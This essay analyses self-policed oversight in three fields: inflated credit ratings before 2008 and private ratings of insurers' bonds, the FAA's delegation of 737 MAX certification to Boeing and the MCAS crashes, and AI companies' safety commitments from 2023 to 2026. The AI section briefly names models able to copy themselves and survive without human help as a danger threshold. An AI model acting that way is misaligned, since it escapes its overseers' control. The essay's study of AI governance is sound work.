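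CDOs also drove out more careful buyers. In the 1990s insurance companies bought many mortgage securities, and specialist firms that guaranteed the bonds also analysed the deals. CDO managers, who earned fees based on the volume of assets they held, outbid them. One manager, Wing Chau, told the commission he had relied on the agencies because their ratings had been so stable.

### What changed inside the agencies

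For their first six decades, the agencies were paid by the investors who read their ratings. In the early 1970s they began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. One common explanation is the photocopier, which let investors share a manual that only one of them had bought. For ordinary company bonds, the conflict of interest was tolerable because an agency had thousands of small customers and could lose any one of them without much harm. Mortgage securities came from a much smaller group of banks, each of which brought many deals.

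Rating complex securities was very lucrative. Angelides (2010) reported in *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* that Moody's revenue from this work grew 523% between 1998 and 2007. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, whose investigations subcommittee studied Moody's and S&P for two years, the three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007 to over $6 billion a year, with most of the increase coming from complex securities.

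A bank could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view, then hiring only those whose answer it liked. A strict agency earned little, and investors never saw its opinion.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs from before the crisis, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If the only problem had been banks shopping for the more lenient agency, tranches that satisfied both should have been safer. The agencies also raised their ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that each was catering to the banks to avoid losing deals to the other, in which case a second rating offered little protection.

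Testimony at the commission's June 2010 hearing accused Moody's managers of deliberately changing the firm's culture so that analysis would never threaten market share or revenue. New Economic Perspectives' *Moody's Business* (2010) reprints part of the testimony. The agencies were also short of analysts. An SEC investigation found that they had struggled to keep up with the number of deals from 2002 onwards, according to Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*.

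Bankers knew how the agencies' models worked and could run versions of them, so they could adjust a pool's contents until it just passed. Few people outside the agencies questioned the models' assumptions. A former head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank told the commission that checking them was not his job. Chau saw his job as building structures that the agencies would approve and investors would buy.

Investors also had reasons not to complain about generous ratings, which let fund managers hold bonds that paid more interest than others of the same grade. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades.

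### How wrong the ratings were

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Moody's gave its top grade to 42,625 of the mortgage securities, including 9,029 in 2006, or more than 30 every working day. By comparison, only four American companies held that grade in 2010, according to the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides. The securities given the top grade in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

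A downgrade is a change of opinion about risk, and many of the downgraded securities kept paying. By 2013 AAA mortgage securities had lost less than 6% on average across good and bad years, though CDOs did much worse. Even a loss of a few per cent is very large for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, especially for a bank holding $1.60 of capital against each $100 of these securities.

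The totals can't show whether the agencies made honest mistakes or bent their standards. Griffin and Tang (2012) came closer to an answer in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* by comparing an agency's ratings with the output of its own main model. For 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they calculated how large a AAA tranche the model would have allowed and compared it with the actual one. In an earlier draft of the study, the actual tranches were 12.1% larger on average. The agency's adjustments to the model's results grew over time and were largest for the CDOs that did worst in the model. The obvious legitimate reasons for overriding a model explained little of this. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

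In the CDOs that Griffin and Tang studied, analysts' judgement made the ratings worse. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's diagnosis was partly the opposite, that banks and agencies had let mathematical models replace judgement. Both criticisms can hold, because the model underestimated correlation and the analysts' adjustments then added to the error.

Before the crisis, politicians had often proposed more competition as a way to fix bad ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this idea by studying how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch grew from a minor firm into a serious rival. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less accurately.

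The weakness of this design is that Fitch may have gained market share for reasons that also affected ratings. If it won customers mainly in industries whose prospects were hard to judge, ratings there would have been less accurate anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the company bond evidence, correcting for this kind of problem. It contrasts Becker and Milbourn's explanation with the view that agencies will not sacrifice their reputation by inflating ratings. The CDO evidence suggests that reputation is not a reliable safeguard, at least in a market where the same few banks brought most of the business and inaccurate ratings took years to come to light.

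### Whether anyone could have known

The agencies' main defence is that nearly everyone misjudged house prices. HousingWire reports that S&P regretted having failed, "like many others", to foresee the speed and extent of the housing downturn. The defence has some merit. Through the summer of 2007, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary assured the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would stay contained. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the worst losses because they kept large amounts of the top CDO tranches, which they would hardly have done had they known the risk. Lenders and banks also misled everyone further along the chain. The commission found that banks sampled the loans they bought, learned that many broke the lenders' own standards, and sold the securities without disclosing this.

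A top rating was supposed to hold up in a bad housing market, even an unexpected one. House prices eventually fell by about 30%. They had fallen only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, as Angelides pointed out. By then they had risen 89% in six years, and Moody's own economics subsidiary had warned of an overheated market in 2006. The Senate subcommittee also released internal documents that, according to Insurance Journal (2011), show Moody's and S&P ignoring their own warnings about mortgages.

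The 4% figure slightly overstates the case against the agencies, because prices had fallen further in some cities and many borrowers needed rising prices to refinance. The early defaults are harder for the agencies to excuse. The share of borrowers who stopped paying within months of taking out a loan nearly doubled between the summer of 2006 and late 2007. Many of these borrowers could never have afforded their loans, and the agencies could have found that out by checking a sample of loan files.

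The most damaging evidence is Griffin and Tang's finding that an agency was most generous to the CDOs that did worst in its own model. A shared mistake about house prices would have made all the ratings too high, but it would not explain this pattern. That mistake probably explains most of the losses. The fees and the competition for deals help explain why the agencies left so little margin for error.

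S&P also denied that its downgrades had helped cause the crisis, arguing that they only reflected losses that were already coming. The Senate report called the mass downgrades the trigger of the crisis "more than any other single event". The Senate's view is plausible because the legal rules that had helped spread the securities also gave their owners reason to sell after a downgrade. When a security lost its top grade, banks had to hold more capital against it and some funds could no longer own it, so many owners were pushed to sell at the same time in a market with few buyers.

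The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". It also blamed the Federal Reserve for failing to set lending standards, the banks for borrowing too much, and Congress for banning the regulation of many derivatives in 2000. The ratings connected these failures by letting bad loans reach buyers around the world, many of whom would have avoided subprime mortgages if these had not been rated AAA. The agencies' grades for ordinary companies remained useful throughout, so closing the agencies would have removed a working safeguard along with a harmful one.

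### What reform changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to inspect the rating agencies every year. S&P later paid $1.375 billion, and Moody's about $864 million, to settle federal and state claims over their pre-crisis ratings.

The Act did little about who pays for ratings, as Insurance Journal noted at the time. The Senate subcommittee suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings, which the Act allowed but did not require. Having investors pay again would solve only part of the problem, because investors who gain from generous ratings would also prefer a generous agency.

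Insurance companies are investors of this kind, but the Act's instruction to remove ratings did not cover them, because the states regulate insurance. The state regulators work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sorts insurers' bonds into risk categories that determine how much capital each insurer needs. After the crisis, the NAIC stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and used estimates of likely losses. For most other bonds, it still converts an approved agency's rating into a risk category automatically, under a system from 2004 that saves its staff from assessing every bond. Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 152,000 securities got their category this way in 2024.

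### Private ratings of insurers' bonds

Life insurers have put a growing share of their money into private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other lenders arrange outside the public bond markets. Many of these investments have a private rating, which the rating agency discloses only to the issuer and selected investors. Insurers can still use these ratings to determine how much capital they must hold. The industry justifies the secrecy by saying that the ratings contain confidential information about borrowers. Critics suspect that secrecy makes inflated ratings easier to obtain, because outside analysts cannot check them.

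Li, Oh and Ricciardi tested this in *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a June 2026 study that the investment writer Swedroe summarises in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. They used the regulatory filings of 650 American life insurers from 2018 to 2025, which record how each bond got its rating. Over that period, privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of the insurers' bonds. Insurers owned by private-equity firms held a larger share than others. Three smaller agencies, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supplied about 86% of the private ratings.

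The researchers then compared bonds with the same grade. Insurers were about twice as likely to have to write down the privately rated bonds within a year, whereas the rates would have been equal if private and public ratings were equally accurate. Private borrowers might differ from public ones in ways that a grade doesn't capture, so the researchers also compared bonds from the same company. The gap was larger in this comparison, and most of it was in junk bonds, where private ratings were associated with an extra 4 to 7 percentage points of write-downs.

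Lowering every private rating by two steps, which the researchers consider a cautious correction, would have raised the insurers' required capital by an average of $4.5 billion a year between 2021 and 2025. That is less than 1% of the privately rated bonds they held at the end of the period, so the shortfall is far smaller than the one behind mortgage securities in 2007. It could be larger in a recession, when many private borrowers would get into trouble at the same time. The study period includes the pandemic but no long slump in lending, and private loans have never been through such a slump at anywhere near their present size.

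A rule change may have added to the pressure on ratings. In 2021 the NAIC replaced its 6 risk categories with 20, which raised capital requirements more for some insurers than for others. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper described in Swedroe's *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek use this change as a natural experiment, since the insurers whose requirements rose most had the most to gain from a lenient agency. They also separate the extra interest investors want for default risk from the extra they want for holding a bond that is hard to sell, because a high interest rate on a privately rated bond could mean either that the rating is too generous or that few people trade the bond.

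The private-rating agencies reject the idea that their standards are weak. Egan-Jones's director of ratings told a conference in January 2026 that the firm's consistency and rigour preserve rating quality even in stressed markets, according to its press release (Egan-Jones, 2026). The firm has a better record than most on one point, since it flagged the troubles of Enron and WorldCom early, but both were large public companies whose bonds anyone could study.

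Insurance regulators have seen the danger much earlier than bank regulators did before 2008. The NAIC's staff have warned for years against relying on ratings "blindly", and in 2026 a working group drafted a system for checking the agencies' work, which it hoped to adopt by the end of the year. The checks would focus on the ratings that most affect insurers' capital. The regulators have also raised some capital charges. From the end of 2026, life insurers need extra capital for certain low-rated slices of corporate-loan pools if the slice makes up 4% of the pool or less, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). A slice that thin can go from no loss to total loss when a few more loans default, so its rating is especially sensitive to a mistake about how correlated defaults are.

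## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to find that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer's employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the new planes had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Like the credit-rating agencies, the employees who did the checks were paid by the company whose product they were judging, but they were also acting for a government regulator.

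### How delegation grew

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Congress allows it because the agency can't employ enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and because the people who design a part usually understand it best.

The fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who were either consultants or company employees, and a contact at the agency supervised each engineer's work. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), fully introduced by 2009, under which it delegated to the company and let the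 company choose the people. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 "authorised representatives", and Boeing managers passed the representatives' questions on to the FAA so that agency engineers would have fewer inquiries to handle.

A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees under the older one knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would. He thought that check had gone. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

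The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and to keep whatever was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept 12, down from 59.

### How a regulator loses its expertise

When a regulator delegates the judging of designs to the manufacturer, its own engineers get less practice at it and the best of them have less reason to stay. Its staff become worse at spotting weak analyses, which makes it harder to argue that the regulator should keep the difficult tasks, so it delegates those as well.

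The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, which meant one engineer for about every 60 Boeing representatives. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. An international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes thought the engineers reviewing the MAX may have lacked the technical insight to judge it because they had been so little involved.

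There were warnings before the crashes. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee manufacturers, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors rather than safety hazards. In February 2017 three unions objected to an FAA reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits months or years later were unlikely to catch an unsafe design. The FAA approved the MAX the next month and went ahead with the reorganisation in July.

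These figures show that the office was too small for its job, but they don't measure how its engineers' skills changed. Tight budgets and better pay in industry could explain some of the weakness. The FAA's own staff survey from 2019 and 2020 is suggestive, since 54% of respondents from its certification service thought it delegated badly. But only a quarter of the safety staff invited replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. The FAA's handling of the software at the centre of the crashes is better evidence, because the agency first kept the review for itself, then delegated it, and then misunderstood the software.

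### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. In the first design, MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

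Boeing had a strong reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It was selling the MAX as a plane that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required such training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Boeing told the House committee in 2020 that the meeting had merely decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the record of the meeting, Boeing would use that name internally and the other description externally.

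Test flights later showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall. On 30 March 2016 the managers of the MAX programme approved a version of MCAS that could act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as far as before. Boeing dropped the requirement for a reading from a second kind of sensor, because that sensor was no use at low speed. A false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which the air meets the wing, could now activate MCAS. The plane had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

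Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA's training specialists to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two steps. By then, knowledge of MCAS was spread among people who had not shared it with each other.

| Who | What they knew | What they missed or kept to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to react to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic" (FAA guidance assumes 4 seconds) | They did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to |
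| FAA test pilots in Seattle | Boeing had redesigned MCAS | They did not tell other FAA offices |
| FAA training specialists | MCAS existed | They learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| The FAA's Boeing office | It had delegated the MCAS work | It also learned of the redesign only after the first crash |
| Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX | He had approved the redesign | He did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly |

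Some of Boeing's representatives saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. His colleagues dismissed these concerns, which never reached the FAA.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. Another crew had survived the same fault on the same plane the day before, because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser. Their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

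After the crash the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting the power. In December its own analysts estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did on 13 March.

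### What the investigators concluded

The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for a lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Its Republican members called the committee's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

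The inspector general, who audits the department independently of both parties, confirmed much of the account but did not allege regulatory capture. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports his finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

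Boeing and the FAA also argued that the certification complied with the rules. This is a poor defence of the system, because it means the rules allowed approval of a plane that one broken sensor could bring down. Others made mistakes too. A Florida repair shop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and investigators rejected the photographs a mechanic offered as proof that he had installed it properly. But sensors sometimes fail, and certification is meant to ensure that a plane can survive such a failure.

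### Whether Boeing captured the FAA

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Firms want subsidies, fixed prices and protection from competitors, and governments can provide all three. A rule worth millions to one company may cost each voter a few cents, so the company lobbies hard, voters barely notice, and politicians give the company what it wants.

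In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, President Trump signed a law that fits this account well, though it came too late to explain why the FAA had approved the MAX in 2017. The law required the FAA to delegate any task that a manufacturer's ODA unit was authorised to do, unless the agency had a safety or public-interest reason to refuse. Boeing had lobbied for it, and probably few passengers had heard of it.

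Stigler's theory explains price controls better than safety rules, because manufacturers lose money when their planes crash. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The theory is also hard to refute. Almost any regulation benefits some firm, so a researcher who expects to find capture can usually point to a firm that benefited.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars were too quick to diagnose regulatory capture, so they set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A researcher must give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately to cause that shift.

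Two of the FAA's decisions come close to passing the test. Its specialists objected to how the MAX's rudder cables were protected and to a change in the lightning protection of Boeing's 787. Managers overruled them both times, and the House committee found that managers made such decisions at Boeing's request. Neither decision contributed to the crashes.

The approval of MCAS is harder to call capture. The training specialists agreed to leave it out of the manual because they didn't know what it could do. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the specialists, although a jury later acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud. Deception alone is not capture, because deceived regulators might have decided correctly if they had known the facts.

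Delegation made the FAA much easier to deceive, and Boeing had helped to extend it. In 2012 a Boeing employee and an FAA manager, Ali Bahrami, jointly chaired an advisory committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand ODA. Bahrami later worked for the aerospace industry's trade association, then returned to the FAA to run aviation safety. This shows that the industry influenced the policy, but not that Boeing wanted more delegation in order to hide unsafe designs, since it may only have wanted faster approvals.

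Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm. The FAA was at most weakly captured, because closing it would have made flying more dangerous. Loss of expertise and Boeing's secrecy explain the approval of MCAS better than capture does. The decision to keep the MAX flying after the Lion Air crash is more suspicious, because the FAA had its own forecast by then, but its managers may have sincerely believed that pilots would now know what to do.

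The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident, which reported in 2012, had stronger evidence of capture. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power at the plant, and three reactors melted down. The inquiry called the disaster man-made and found that the power companies had captured their regulators. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the early 1990s another safety body had asked the companies to draft the reasons they need not prepare for a long power cut. From 2006 the regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off its electricity, yet the regulator did not force TEPCO to act.

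The Japanese regulators knew about the danger and tolerated it, whereas most of the FAA's staff did not know what MCAS could do. Expertise mattered in Japan too, where the inquiry found that the power companies' superior knowledge had helped them dominate their regulators. Japan abolished the main regulator in 2012 and restricted its replacement's staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power.

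### The case for delegation

The FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, which defends delegation. Even a much larger FAA would have to rely on Boeing for most of its data. If it tried to check everything itself, new planes, including safer ones, would take longer to reach airlines. Like Boeing, drug companies and AI developers test their own products partly because they know them best.

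Commercial flying also became far safer while the FAA was delegating. Fatalities per 100 million passengers in the United States fell by 95% in the twenty years to 2018, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

This record supports delegation in general better than it supports the version that the FAA introduced after 2005. Many of the planes in service in those years had won approval under the older system. Boeing developed both the 787 and the MAX under ODA, and the FAA grounded both. It grounded the 787 in January 2013 after batteries caught fire or gave off smoke on two planes. Two designs are a very small sample, and the House committee accepted that ODA was not to blame for everything that went wrong with them. Much of the fall in deaths also came from better pilot training, cockpit warning systems and the reporting of near misses. The 95% figure covers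 only American aviation, so it would not have included either MAX crash.

Investigators mostly wanted to keep delegation but repair it. The FAA can use company engineers while choosing them itself and talking to them directly, as it did under the older system.

### Reform and the door-plug accident

Congress restored parts of the older system in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA approves the people a manufacturer appoints to its ODA unit, who may speak to the agency directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with their work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and limits the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including those about how pilots will react. Two months later the inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (Gates,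 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA was still short of engineering resources and had not set up thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives.

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly, whereas a type certificate approves the design itself. According to View from the Wing, officials tried to return this power to Boeing in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for doing so and, for the 787, had relied on only three inspections.

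On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and nobody had replaced the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA had issued the plane's airworthiness certificate itself, having taken that power back from Boeing. This did nothing to prevent this kind of mistake, because by the final inspection the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

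The FAA responded by capping production of the MAX at 38 planes a month and sending more inspectors into the factories. A later audit by the inspector general still found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth).

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, as Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité des 737* (2026) reports. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings had been comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has issued all routine airworthiness certificates for both planes.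 It still cannot approve the designs of new MAX models by itself.

The alternating weeks were a much better test than three inspections, because both sides were certifying planes from the same production lines. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and similar findings could mean that both sides were careful or that both missed the same defects. Boeing also knew the FAA was comparing their findings. The FAA's best argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they might have noticed the missing bolts. But it no longer has its own certificates to compare with Boeing's, so it will depend on those inspections and its audits to find out if Boeing's standards slip.

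## AI companies' safety commitments and tests, 2023 to 2026

Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX on behalf of a government agency and against that agency's rules. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have mostly written their own rules and done their own checks. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first set of rules in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

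These policies offer the public two protections: a written promise to stop if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards for it are ready, and tests to detect when a model has become that dangerous. A company needs the tests to know when it must keep the promise, and the results make no difference unless somebody has agreed to act on them.

### The promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because the model sometimes gave information useful for making weapons, but too unreliably to matter. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe"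 to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

Each level came with safeguards. Some protected the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limited what users could get the model to do. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could put the safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

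In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It could imagine loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe, and then only after consulting governments. But the board could amend the policy, including this commitment, at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies.

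The exception grew in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund, version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers believed the summary. The promise came closest to hollowing out at this stage, because its name and headline wording stayed the same while a footnote made it depend on what other companies did.

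Version 2.2 also made the safeguards for level 3 easier to meet. The earlier security standard did not cover the most highly skilled insiders working for a foreign state, but it covered all others. The new one did not cover any sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in the same month, May 2025. It called the revision minor, and it may well have been unable to stop such employees in the time available. Still, a safety commitment binds a company much less than the word suggests if the company can redefine the standard in the month it has to meet it.

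### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It splits the earlier safeguards into those Anthropic plans to implement whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Many of the stronger safeguards moved to the second group, including security good enough to prevent state-backed theft of model weights.

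| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | Assess the risk in a published report and explain why the benefits justify it |
| If rivals are careless | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | No duty to delay |
| Owed whatever rivals do | The safeguards for each level before reaching it | Current level 3 protections, regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
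| Who decides | Managers, who report to the board and the Trust | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, with approval from the board and the Trust if rivals' risks play a major part in the case |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is adequately safe, it will hold back until it is at least as safe as they are.

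Suppose three companies are close to building a model of this kind. If Anthropic is far ahead, the first commitment applies. If the other two are both careful, the second applies. If one of them is careless and level with Anthropic, neither applies. This last case is an arms race, when the public would most want somebody to stop and a company would lose the most by stopping.

In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. Like any company, it already was, and the sentence gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to. Williams and Freund describe the overall change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

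### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 to take account of rivals' safeguards. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability, meaning that it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of severe harm, also needs them during development. But if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model at either level without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own requirements in that area of capability. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

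OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this line.

The conditions are stricter than that sentence suggests, but the lower limit on OpenAI's safeguards depends on the least careful company. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI could then drop to any score above 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That conclusion is easier to reach when rivals' safeguards are weaker, because people who can already get dangerous help elsewhere gain less from a second source. OpenAI's internal safety group advises on this, and its leadership decides. Anthropic had ruled out this reasoning in its 2023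 footnote.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's present policy in one respect. OpenAI must show that a rival has behaved badly before it relaxes a safeguard, while Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it finds that it is well ahead or that its rivals are behaving well. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards but Anthropic doesn't have to delay.

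### The argument from competition

Both companies rely on the idea that one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. Suppose companies A and B are equally close to building a dangerous model, and each decides whether to pause until its safeguards are ready. The table ranks the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
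| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An unconditional promise like the one of 2023 commits A to the top row, so B continues and A gets its worst outcome. If A instead promises to pause only if B does, and B believes it, B must choose between pausing together, worth 3, and racing together, worth 2, so B pauses. In this game a conditional promise protects the public better than an unconditional one, which is an argument for version 3.0. But a conditional promise only works if A can check what B is doing. Anthropic's version requires strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so one secretive company is enough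 to release Anthropic from the promise.

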